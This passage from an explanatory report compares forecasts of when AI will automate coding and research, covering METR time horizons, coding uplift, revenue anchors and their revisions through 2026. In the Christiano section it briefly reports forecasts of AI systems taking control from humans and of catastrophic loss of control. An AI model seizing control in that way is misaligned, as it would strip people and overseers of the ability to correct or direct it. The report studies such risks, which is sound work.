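Most of the April change therefore came from a faster measured trend, but part of that speedup came from a change in the tasks METR used to measure it. Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed their shorter doubling times to METR's revised task suite, new models that continued the fast trend, and their own further analysis, but didn't say how much each contributed. METR's fitted doubling times had fallen by about a fifth when it revised its tasks, so the new suite could account for all of Lifland's 18% cut and most of Kokotajlo's 27%. The revised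 suite has more long tasks and is probably the better measure, so the earlier forecasts may have started from a trend that was too slow.

Kokotajlo's lower threshold was based on his impression of Opus 4.6, and METR's data did not show that a one-year horizon would be enough. The group also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies predicted automated research even sooner than the group did, but the group gave their claims little weight because many other researchers disagreed.

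### Grading the scenario

The group also made forecasts by comparing real events with the *AI 2027* scenario. It estimated how fast events were progressing relative to the scenario and extended the remaining timeline to match. Its figures are consistent with the Automated Coder arriving about 20 months into the scenario. That would take 27 months from April 2025 at 75% of the scenario's pace, ending in mid-2027, or 33 months at 60%, ending in early 2028.

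The AI Futures Project's estimate of AI progress depends on which measures it averages. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the group's February self-assessment put progress at about two-thirds of the expected pace. Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the speed-up from AI had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. A member of the group replied that revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it.

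In August the group raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. It said that progress on AI's speed-up of research still looked much slower, partly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. This complicates the comparison, since lowering the starting estimate can by itself put a forecast behind schedule.

### August 2026: coding uplift as an anchor

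In December, Kokotajlo wrote that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift than time horizons if the data existed. By August, Lifland and colleagues thought they had enough data to do so. They were also unhappy with time horizons, because the required horizon was unclear and people disagreed strongly about the curve.

The simplest version of the AI Futures Project's forecast uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift is 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that uplift at the milestone will be 20. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. The table varies his numbers one at a time.

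| What changes | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Nothing | May 2028 |
| Uplift at the milestone is 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |
| Uplift doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Current uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | April 2030 |

The threshold affects the forecast date much less here than it did with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, while going from Kokotajlo's one-year horizon to Lifland's 125 years takes seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each. The uncertainty now comes from the current reading. The two values in the last rows, 1.04 and 4, give milestone dates 31 months apart.

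Both values are based on evidence. METR's study of developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April gave a geometric mean of 4. Kokotajlo also considered Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole.

The growth rate is also rough. Anthropic's surveys gave an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 seven months later, so uplift minus one had doubled every two months. But the September figure was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the April figure was a geometric mean. The April survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend. The group corrected for this jump by dating Mythos to when the trend would have reached its level, which lengthened the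 doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

Anthropic staff reported 12-fold productivity in the autumn, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. If their true coding uplift were 12, uplift minus one would be 11, less than one doubling away from 19, and Kokotajlo's model would date the Automated Coder to March 2027. These self-reports are too weak to supply the starting value, but their trend can still be useful if people exaggerate by the same factor each time.

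The full model uses uplift differently, with a curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do as effective compute grows. The forecasters choose today's uplift, its current growth rate and the curve's shape, and the model calculates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Uplift grows faster than exponentially near the milestone, as AI takes over the last human tasks, and AI's contribution to research speeds up the growth of effective compute.

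### Revenue, and three methods that agreed

The group's other new anchor was revenue. It fitted an exponential curve relating the Epoch Capabilities Index to the leading AI company's annual revenue, then guessed how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 index points, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected growth to slow, so their median estimates were for revenue to multiply by five to seven each year. At those rates, a tenfold error in the revenue threshold moves the date by 14 to 17 months.

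The group gave uplift the most weight. Revenue is easy to count, but a company can increase it without better AI, for example by using more of its chips to serve customers. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift but harder to connect to the milestone.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him basically the same date, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves limited weight because he chose the inputs to all three. The group said it tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but conceded it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift values. The three methods also share one projection of effective compute, so an error in it would move all their dates together.

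In August, Kokotajlo's median moved about seven months earlier, from mid-2028 to November 2027. The horizon anchor now gave nearly the same date as the new anchors, so the change of unit can't explain much of the move. He took one month off the model's date because of the scenario grading. The rest must come from other inputs or from a change in what the forecasts assume. The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, whereas the authors had not previously agreed on whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns.

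The August chart from Lifland and colleagues also includes Brendan Halstead, who was publishing his own forecast for the first time.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters nearly agree on how soon an Automated Coder could arrive, but differ by 40 years on how late it could arrive. They disagree partly about how far to trust the model. Halstead's run of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he cut to 60% because the model's forecast seemed too confident. He also worried that AI's reliability and honesty might improve more slowly than its technical skill and hold coding back.

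### November 2026: turning a speed-up into a date

METR's estimates for Anthropic (1.9 times the old rate, with about 80% of the increase due to AI) imply an AI-driven speed-up of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or roughly 1.7. Making each researcher 1.7 times as productive would speed up research by much less, because research also needs compute for experiments. Under Greenblatt's rule for research speed, researchers would have to be about 2.6 times as productive to produce a 1.7-times speed-up.

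The result surprised the group. Three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the forecast chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. The group moved its attention from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and Lifland and colleagues estimated its arrival date in several ways.

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Extend staff's self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
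| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match 1.7 | February 2027 |

The third method gives July if AI contributed almost nothing a year earlier, because the whole speed-up must then have happened within twelve months. It gives December if the self-reports were accurate and AI had already been helping.

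The straight-line method estimates where AI's research taste falls within the range of human researchers and how fast it is moving through that range, then calculates when it will match the best of them. It assumes that the recent faster pace stays constant.

The full model allows the pace to increase. The forecasters run it many times with different parameter values, keep only the runs in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 matches 1.7, and take their median SAR date. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. A SAR must match the best researcher, and Lifland estimates that the best get about four times as much value from each experiment as the median. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because the runs that met both conditions had been accelerating more slowly.

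This filtering is a fairly clean test of how much the data matter, because it leaves the unit, the curve and the ranges of parameter values unchanged. In August Kokotajlo had given a SAR a 50% chance by the end of 2028. If the filtered runs used his settings, the METR estimate alone brought that date forward by about 22 months. But fewer than 4% of his original runs had reached 1.7, so the new date depends on how the model behaves in a part of its range that its makers had thought unlikely.

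It also depends on treating 1.7 as known, although METR's range for the overall rate was 1.3 to 3. A rough extrapolation shows how much this matters. It assumes that the AI-driven speed-up was 1.2 in May, that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, and that a SAR would make progress ten times as fast, an invented threshold.

| Overall rate | AI-driven speed-up in November | Doubling time | Tenfold speed-up |
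|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 | 23 months | Late 2036 |
| 1.9 times | 1.7 | 3.3 months | November 2027 |
| 3 times | 2.6 | 2 months | April 2027 |

The top row overstates the uncertainty, since a lower figure for November would probably mean a lower one for May too. But if the true rate is near the bottom of METR's range, little changed between May and November, and the evidence for a SAR in 2027 mostly disappears.

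The forecasters expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. According to thezvi, Lifland's SAR median had been about 2030, so his date moved roughly three years earlier in three months, the largest change in the series. The group named METR's report as the biggest reason.

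Time horizons gave no comparable surprise, so the choice of measure still mattered. METR's new task suite, published ten days after the forecast, showed horizons doubling every 3.6 months, close to the four months Kokotajlo had assumed since April. A forecaster who used only that trend would have brought the date forward by a few months, while one who used Anthropic's internal index brought it forward by years.

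### Criticisms and caveats

A common complaint is that the group changed its mind too late. Zvi argues that many of the November updates corrected earlier failures to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. The group had given such claims little weight in April, but company staff have reasons to exaggerate and METR is independent, so it was reasonable to wait for METR's investigation. People outside the group were also surprised. Zvi notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

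The size of the change in the AI Futures Project's estimate of AI's speed-up is a reason for caution. A reader of the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* had asked whether big swings in its forecast dates would be visible long in advance or could happen with little warning. In February, the speed-up was at 17% of what the AI 2027 scenario predicted. By November, the group put it five months ahead of the scenario. Part of that change is real acceleration, and part is probably a different way of estimating a quantity that nobody can measure directly.

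The move away from time horizons weakens one of the main objections to the earlier forecasts. Naam found a gap between benchmark horizons and real work, which counts against forecasts that treat the two as the same. That gap doesn't carry over to uplift and research speed, which describe what happens inside companies. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* argues that forecasters extrapolate what is easy to measure instead of how close AI is to doing AI research, and this criticism still applies. METR's estimate of the overall acceleration comes largely from benchmark scores, and the group's evidence on research taste has the same limitation. A preliminary test by P-Zero Research found that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans, but only on tasks with verifiable answers.

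Lifland and colleagues wrote the November post quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They tried to work out why their model had been so wrong in August but could not settle on an explanation. Until they find one, they can't tell whether the same fault affects the February 2027 date, which comes from the same model.

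## Other published forecasts compared

Most forecasters outside the AI Futures Project also start from METR's time horizons, but they extrapolate the trend to different endpoints. Forecasts published between 2024 and 2026 give dates for events as different as an AI finishing a week-long programming task and the arrival of an AI able to overthrow a government. A few forecasters used no measured trend.

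### Forecasts of task length

In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 report on biological anchors, forecast the longest 50% time horizon on METR's chart at the end of the year, rather than a date for a milestone. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* says that the best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours and that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. That trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up, so she set her median at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

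She withdrew the forecast seven weeks later, after METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. She didn't take that estimate literally, but with ten months left she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was over 100 hours, with the caveat "if we could measure this", because she doubted that METR could build hard enough tasks in time.

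Anthropic made a similar forecast in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. It put the doubling time at roughly four months and said that, if the trend held, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. In September, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers, in which some tentative extrapolations suggested that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

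Both dates look cautious compared with METR's November figures. A 40-hour horizon in September 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach two work-weeks around Christmas and two work-months in August 2027. The paper's date is 11 months, or three doublings, later. That is a reasonable allowance for research being harder than programming, or for requiring AI to succeed more than half the time.

The LessWrong post that put growth at tenfold a year also estimated how longer horizons would affect research. It said that if the pace lasted through 2027, models in early 2028 would have horizons of about six months, probably enough to double the speed of research inside AI companies. Its best guess was that the pace would not last and doublings would take seven months again by the end of 2026.

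### Forecasts without a unit

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports a panel's judgements about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist. It defines AGI as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting contests.

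The assumption matters because, for anyone who holds both median views, the overall probability reaches 50% only after 2050. With a total chance of 80%, it reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%.

Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He sees a high risk that AI systems will take control from humans within three years, and some risk within 6 to 12 months. He says nobody has a quantitative model or a set of comparable past events for calculating the probability.

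Part of Paul Christiano's forecast extends a trend. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports him saying that another four years of progress like that since 2018 could produce billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within those four years. His shorter dates depend on AI speeding up its own development. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes the host's summary that, if nobody slows down, there is a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year that could overthrow the government.

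Christiano also cited a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, which tests AI on freelance jobs of about 10 hours. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that success rose from under 2% to about 40% in a year. On METR's logistic curve with s at 1, this means the 50% horizon rose from 12 minutes to 6 hours 40 minutes, or five doublings in twelve months. The horizon started much lower than on METR's own tasks and grew faster. The calculation assumes that longer freelance jobs are harder for AI, which OpenAI's SWE-Lancer results gave some reason to doubt.

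Infobae reports that within two months he raised his probability of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, based on data he considered weak. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. Because no formula connects the evidence to these numbers, an outsider can't check how much of the change each piece of evidence justified.

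OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a target, and the company has published no calculation behind it. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher model that can advance deep learning and alignment by then. A company can pick such a date to motivate its staff or attract investors.

### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Month | Unit | Curve | Threshold | Milestone | Date |
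|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Effective compute | Steady growth | 5 orders of magnitude above GPT-4 | AI does an AI researcher's job | 2027 |
| METR | March 2025 | 50% horizon | Doubles every 7 months | Work-month | Many month-long software tasks | By early 2030 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% horizon | Slightly faster than the 2019–2025 trend | 24 hours | None | End of 2026 |
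| LessWrong post | Early 2026 | 50% horizon | Tenfold a year | About 6 months | Research twice as fast | Early 2028 |
| Kwa | February 2026 | Effective compute | Logistic | 99% of tasks | AI research almost fully automated | Late 2032 |
| Cotra | March 2026 | 50% horizon | Recent pace continues | Over 100 hours | None | End of 2026 |
| Kokotajlo, in the AI Futures Project update | April 2026 | 80% horizon | Superexponential | 1 year | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
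| Anthropic | June 2026 | Time horizon | Doubles every 4 months | Weeks | None | 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | June 2026 | None | None | None | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 |
| More than 20 researchers | September 2026 | Length of research project | Tentative extrapolations | Months | AI automates such projects | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI-driven speed-up | Several | Depends on method | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
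| Christiano | November 2026 | None | None | None | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 by late 2027 |
| OpenAI | 2026 | None | None | None | AI researcher model | March 2028 (target) |

### Why the dates differ

Some rows give different dates without contradicting each other, because they forecast different events. Anthropic's 2027 date for AI that can do a two-week task is compatible with Kwa's 2032 date for automating 99% of research, since an AI that can do the first may still be far from the second. thezvi lists half a dozen events that people mean by "timelines", including AI taking over its own development, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and human extinction.

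The widest gap in the table is harder to explain this way. The AI Futures forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That milestone is at least as demanding as the institute's definition of AGI, yet the institute's experts expect AGI more than 20 years later. The institute's date may include a few years for panellists to agree that AGI exists, and it surveyed them before METR's report on Anthropic. But most of the gap seems to come from disagreement about whether current trends will continue. The institute has written that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Survey forecasts can also change a lot when the milestone stays the same. Sarma and colleagues note that between two surveys a year apart, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13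 years earlier, and the date for automating all labour moved 48 years earlier.

Different thresholds account for much of the spread in dates among people who use METR's chart. Lifland requires 125 work-years for an Automated Coder. A much lower threshold might be enough if a company can divide long projects into short pieces. Cotra adds that longer jobs split more easily. Several people can't usefully debug one failing test together, but a month-long job splits fairly well, and nearly all multi-year projects are already collections of smaller ones. On that view, 80 hours might be enough for many software projects. Going from 80 hours to 125 work-years takes 11.6 doublings, or three and a half years at 3.6 months each.

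Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months, which would put the threshold at about 330 hours, two doublings above 80. One of her colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by the time a large team needs rather than the time one person needs. A year-long project that splits easily would then rate as much less difficult.

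The LessWrong post presents both sides of a disagreement about the time-horizon curve. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, the post's fast pace reaches a horizon of six work-months in early 2028, matching the post's prediction. If the doubling time lengthens to seven months at the start of 2027, the horizon reaches six work-months in late January 2029.

### One milestone in five units

The next table uses the same starting date, 1 November 2026, and the same milestone, the Automated Coder, throughout to isolate the effect of the unit. The lower threshold is Kokotajlo's one work-year at 80% success, and the higher is Lifland's 125 work-years. The starting horizon is the 8.8 hours that Naam inferred for METR's tasks, and each doubling of the horizon takes the same time.

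Three of the units need a conversion. Each doubling of the horizon counts as 5 points on the index. It also takes 4.6 times as much effective compute, the rate Whitfill and colleagues found. Naam's 33-fold gap converts METR's hours into hours of real work at OpenAI. Coding uplift has its own thresholds, 20 and 32, and starts from Kokotajlo's August estimate, carried forward to November.

| Unit | Reading on 1 November 2026 | Rate | Date, lower threshold | Date, higher threshold |
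|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | 2.4 | Uplift minus one doubles every 5 months | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| METR's time horizon | 8.8 hours | Doubles every 3.6 months | March 2029 | April 2031 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 39 or 74 points below the threshold | 14 points a year | August 2029 | February 2032 |
| Horizon on OpenAI's real work | 16 minutes | Doubles every 5 months | February 2030 | December 2032 |
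| Effective compute | 7.8 or 14.8 doublings of the horizon below the threshold | Grows 13-fold a year | June 2031 | August 2035 |
| Arena rating | 1527 on the text board | 69 points a year | No date | No date |
| Expenditure horizon | $3,300 | No measured trend | No date | No date |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | Two very different rates | No date | No date |

Changing the unit moves the date by about three years with the lower threshold and by seven years with the higher one. Moving from the lower threshold to the higher adds four months if the unit is coding uplift, where both thresholds are close to the current reading, and more than four years if it is effective compute.

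The rows are less independent than they appear. Only the time horizon and coding uplift have thresholds that someone has argued for directly. For the index and effective compute, a forecaster has to borrow the Automated Coder threshold from the time horizon, in hours, so their dates differ from METR's only because of their growth rates. The index implies that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and effective compute implies every seven. At Anthropic's faster recent rate of 26.6 points a year, the index date with the lower threshold would be earlier, in April 2028.

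OpenAI's row depends on dividing both the starting horizon and the threshold by 33. A forecaster who thinks an Automated Coder must handle a full year of OpenAI's own work has to add five doublings, which moves the lower-threshold date to March 2032. The row uses the five-month doubling time from the 50% horizon because the 80% horizon's estimate of 19 months is so fragile. Using 19 months instead gives 2039.

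The last three units yield no date because nobody knows what reading on any of them would correspond to an Automated Coder.

Changing only the curve has a similar effect to changing the unit. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the dates in METR's row move from March 2029 and April 2031 to July 2028 and March 2029. Lifland's threshold with an accelerating curve therefore gives the same month, March 2029, as Kokotajlo's threshold with a constant doubling time.

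### How earlier extrapolations turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of automated research, but several forecasts of METR's readings have come due or nearly so.

| Forecast | Predicted horizon | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast case discussed by Greenblatt | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 18 minutes (GPT-5) | 1.8 doublings too long |
| 2019–2025 trend | Under 20 hours by end of 2026 | About 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra, September) | At least 1 doubling too short |
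| Cotra's January median | 24 hours by end of 2026 | About 40 hours | At least 0.7 doublings too short |
| *AI 2027* scenario, 80% success | Months by late 2026 | About 9 hours, inferred | About 5 doublings too long |

The first row was never anyone's central forecast. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check, and that an 8-hour horizon by August would have been consistent with those arguments. Models reached that horizon about half a year later. Lee reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, twice the figure for GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier, so models passed 8 hours sometime that winter.

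In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. Forecasters who relied on the historical trend at that point would have underestimated progress in 2026, while those who expected a jump would have overestimated it in 2025.

Cotra's January forecast, by contrast, was too low. The September reading matched her 80th percentile with almost four months of the year left. In March she replaced that forecast with one of over 100 hours by December, which is still unresolved. If horizons double every 3.6 months from Astra's level, they will reach about 85 hours at the end of the year, or about 100 at METR's fastest fitted rate. The old and new task suites may not be exactly comparable, but their scales would have to differ by a factor of two for the long trend to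 hold.

*AI 2027* was a deliberately fast scenario, and its time horizons were much longer than the measured ones. Naam calculates that it overestimated the length of real-world tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100. But the AI Futures Project interprets METR's November report as showing that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. The scenario therefore looks much too fast if judged by task length, but slightly slow if judged by AI's effect on research.

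### From a good fit to a date

The LessWrong post gives the most direct test of predicting research speed from a benchmark. Its fast curve, which grows tenfold a year from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, gives about 45 hours in September, close to the 40 that METR measured. But the post also predicted that research would go twice as fast at a horizon of about six months, and METR estimated that Anthropic had almost reached that speed in October 2026, when the best public horizon was a work week. The predicted six-month horizon was therefore 4.6 doublings too high, an error several times larger than the one in Cotra's forecast of the horizon itself. It was 2.6 doublings too high even if Anthropic's unreleased models could handle month-long tasks, which no published measurement shows.

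METR's estimate of the speed-up is uncertain, and part of the speed-up may have other causes. But the case shows that a straight-line trend can continue as expected while the event tied to it arrives more than a year early. The event could as easily arrive late. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Even if AI made no progress on choosing directions, METR's software chart could still rise on schedule, because almost none of its tasks require that skill.

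A good fit does justify short forecasts of the same benchmark. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time barely changes across analyses, so it is reasonable to expect the next few readings to land within a doubling or so of the line, unless the pace changes. When the first chart came out, Megan Kinniment of METR cautioned that the projection to month-long tasks rested on controlled tests and left out real-world factors, and that practical use would need higher reliability. Her interview is summarised in Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025).

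The difficulty also affects people who plan around thresholds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise their assumptions about long timelines when AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself, or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. According to Cotra, agents had already met the first condition in early 2026 for very precisely specified projects, such as a compiler that would take a person weeks or months. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them. Whether AI has passed the RAND threshold depends on how much a person has to specify first, which METR's hours don't measure.
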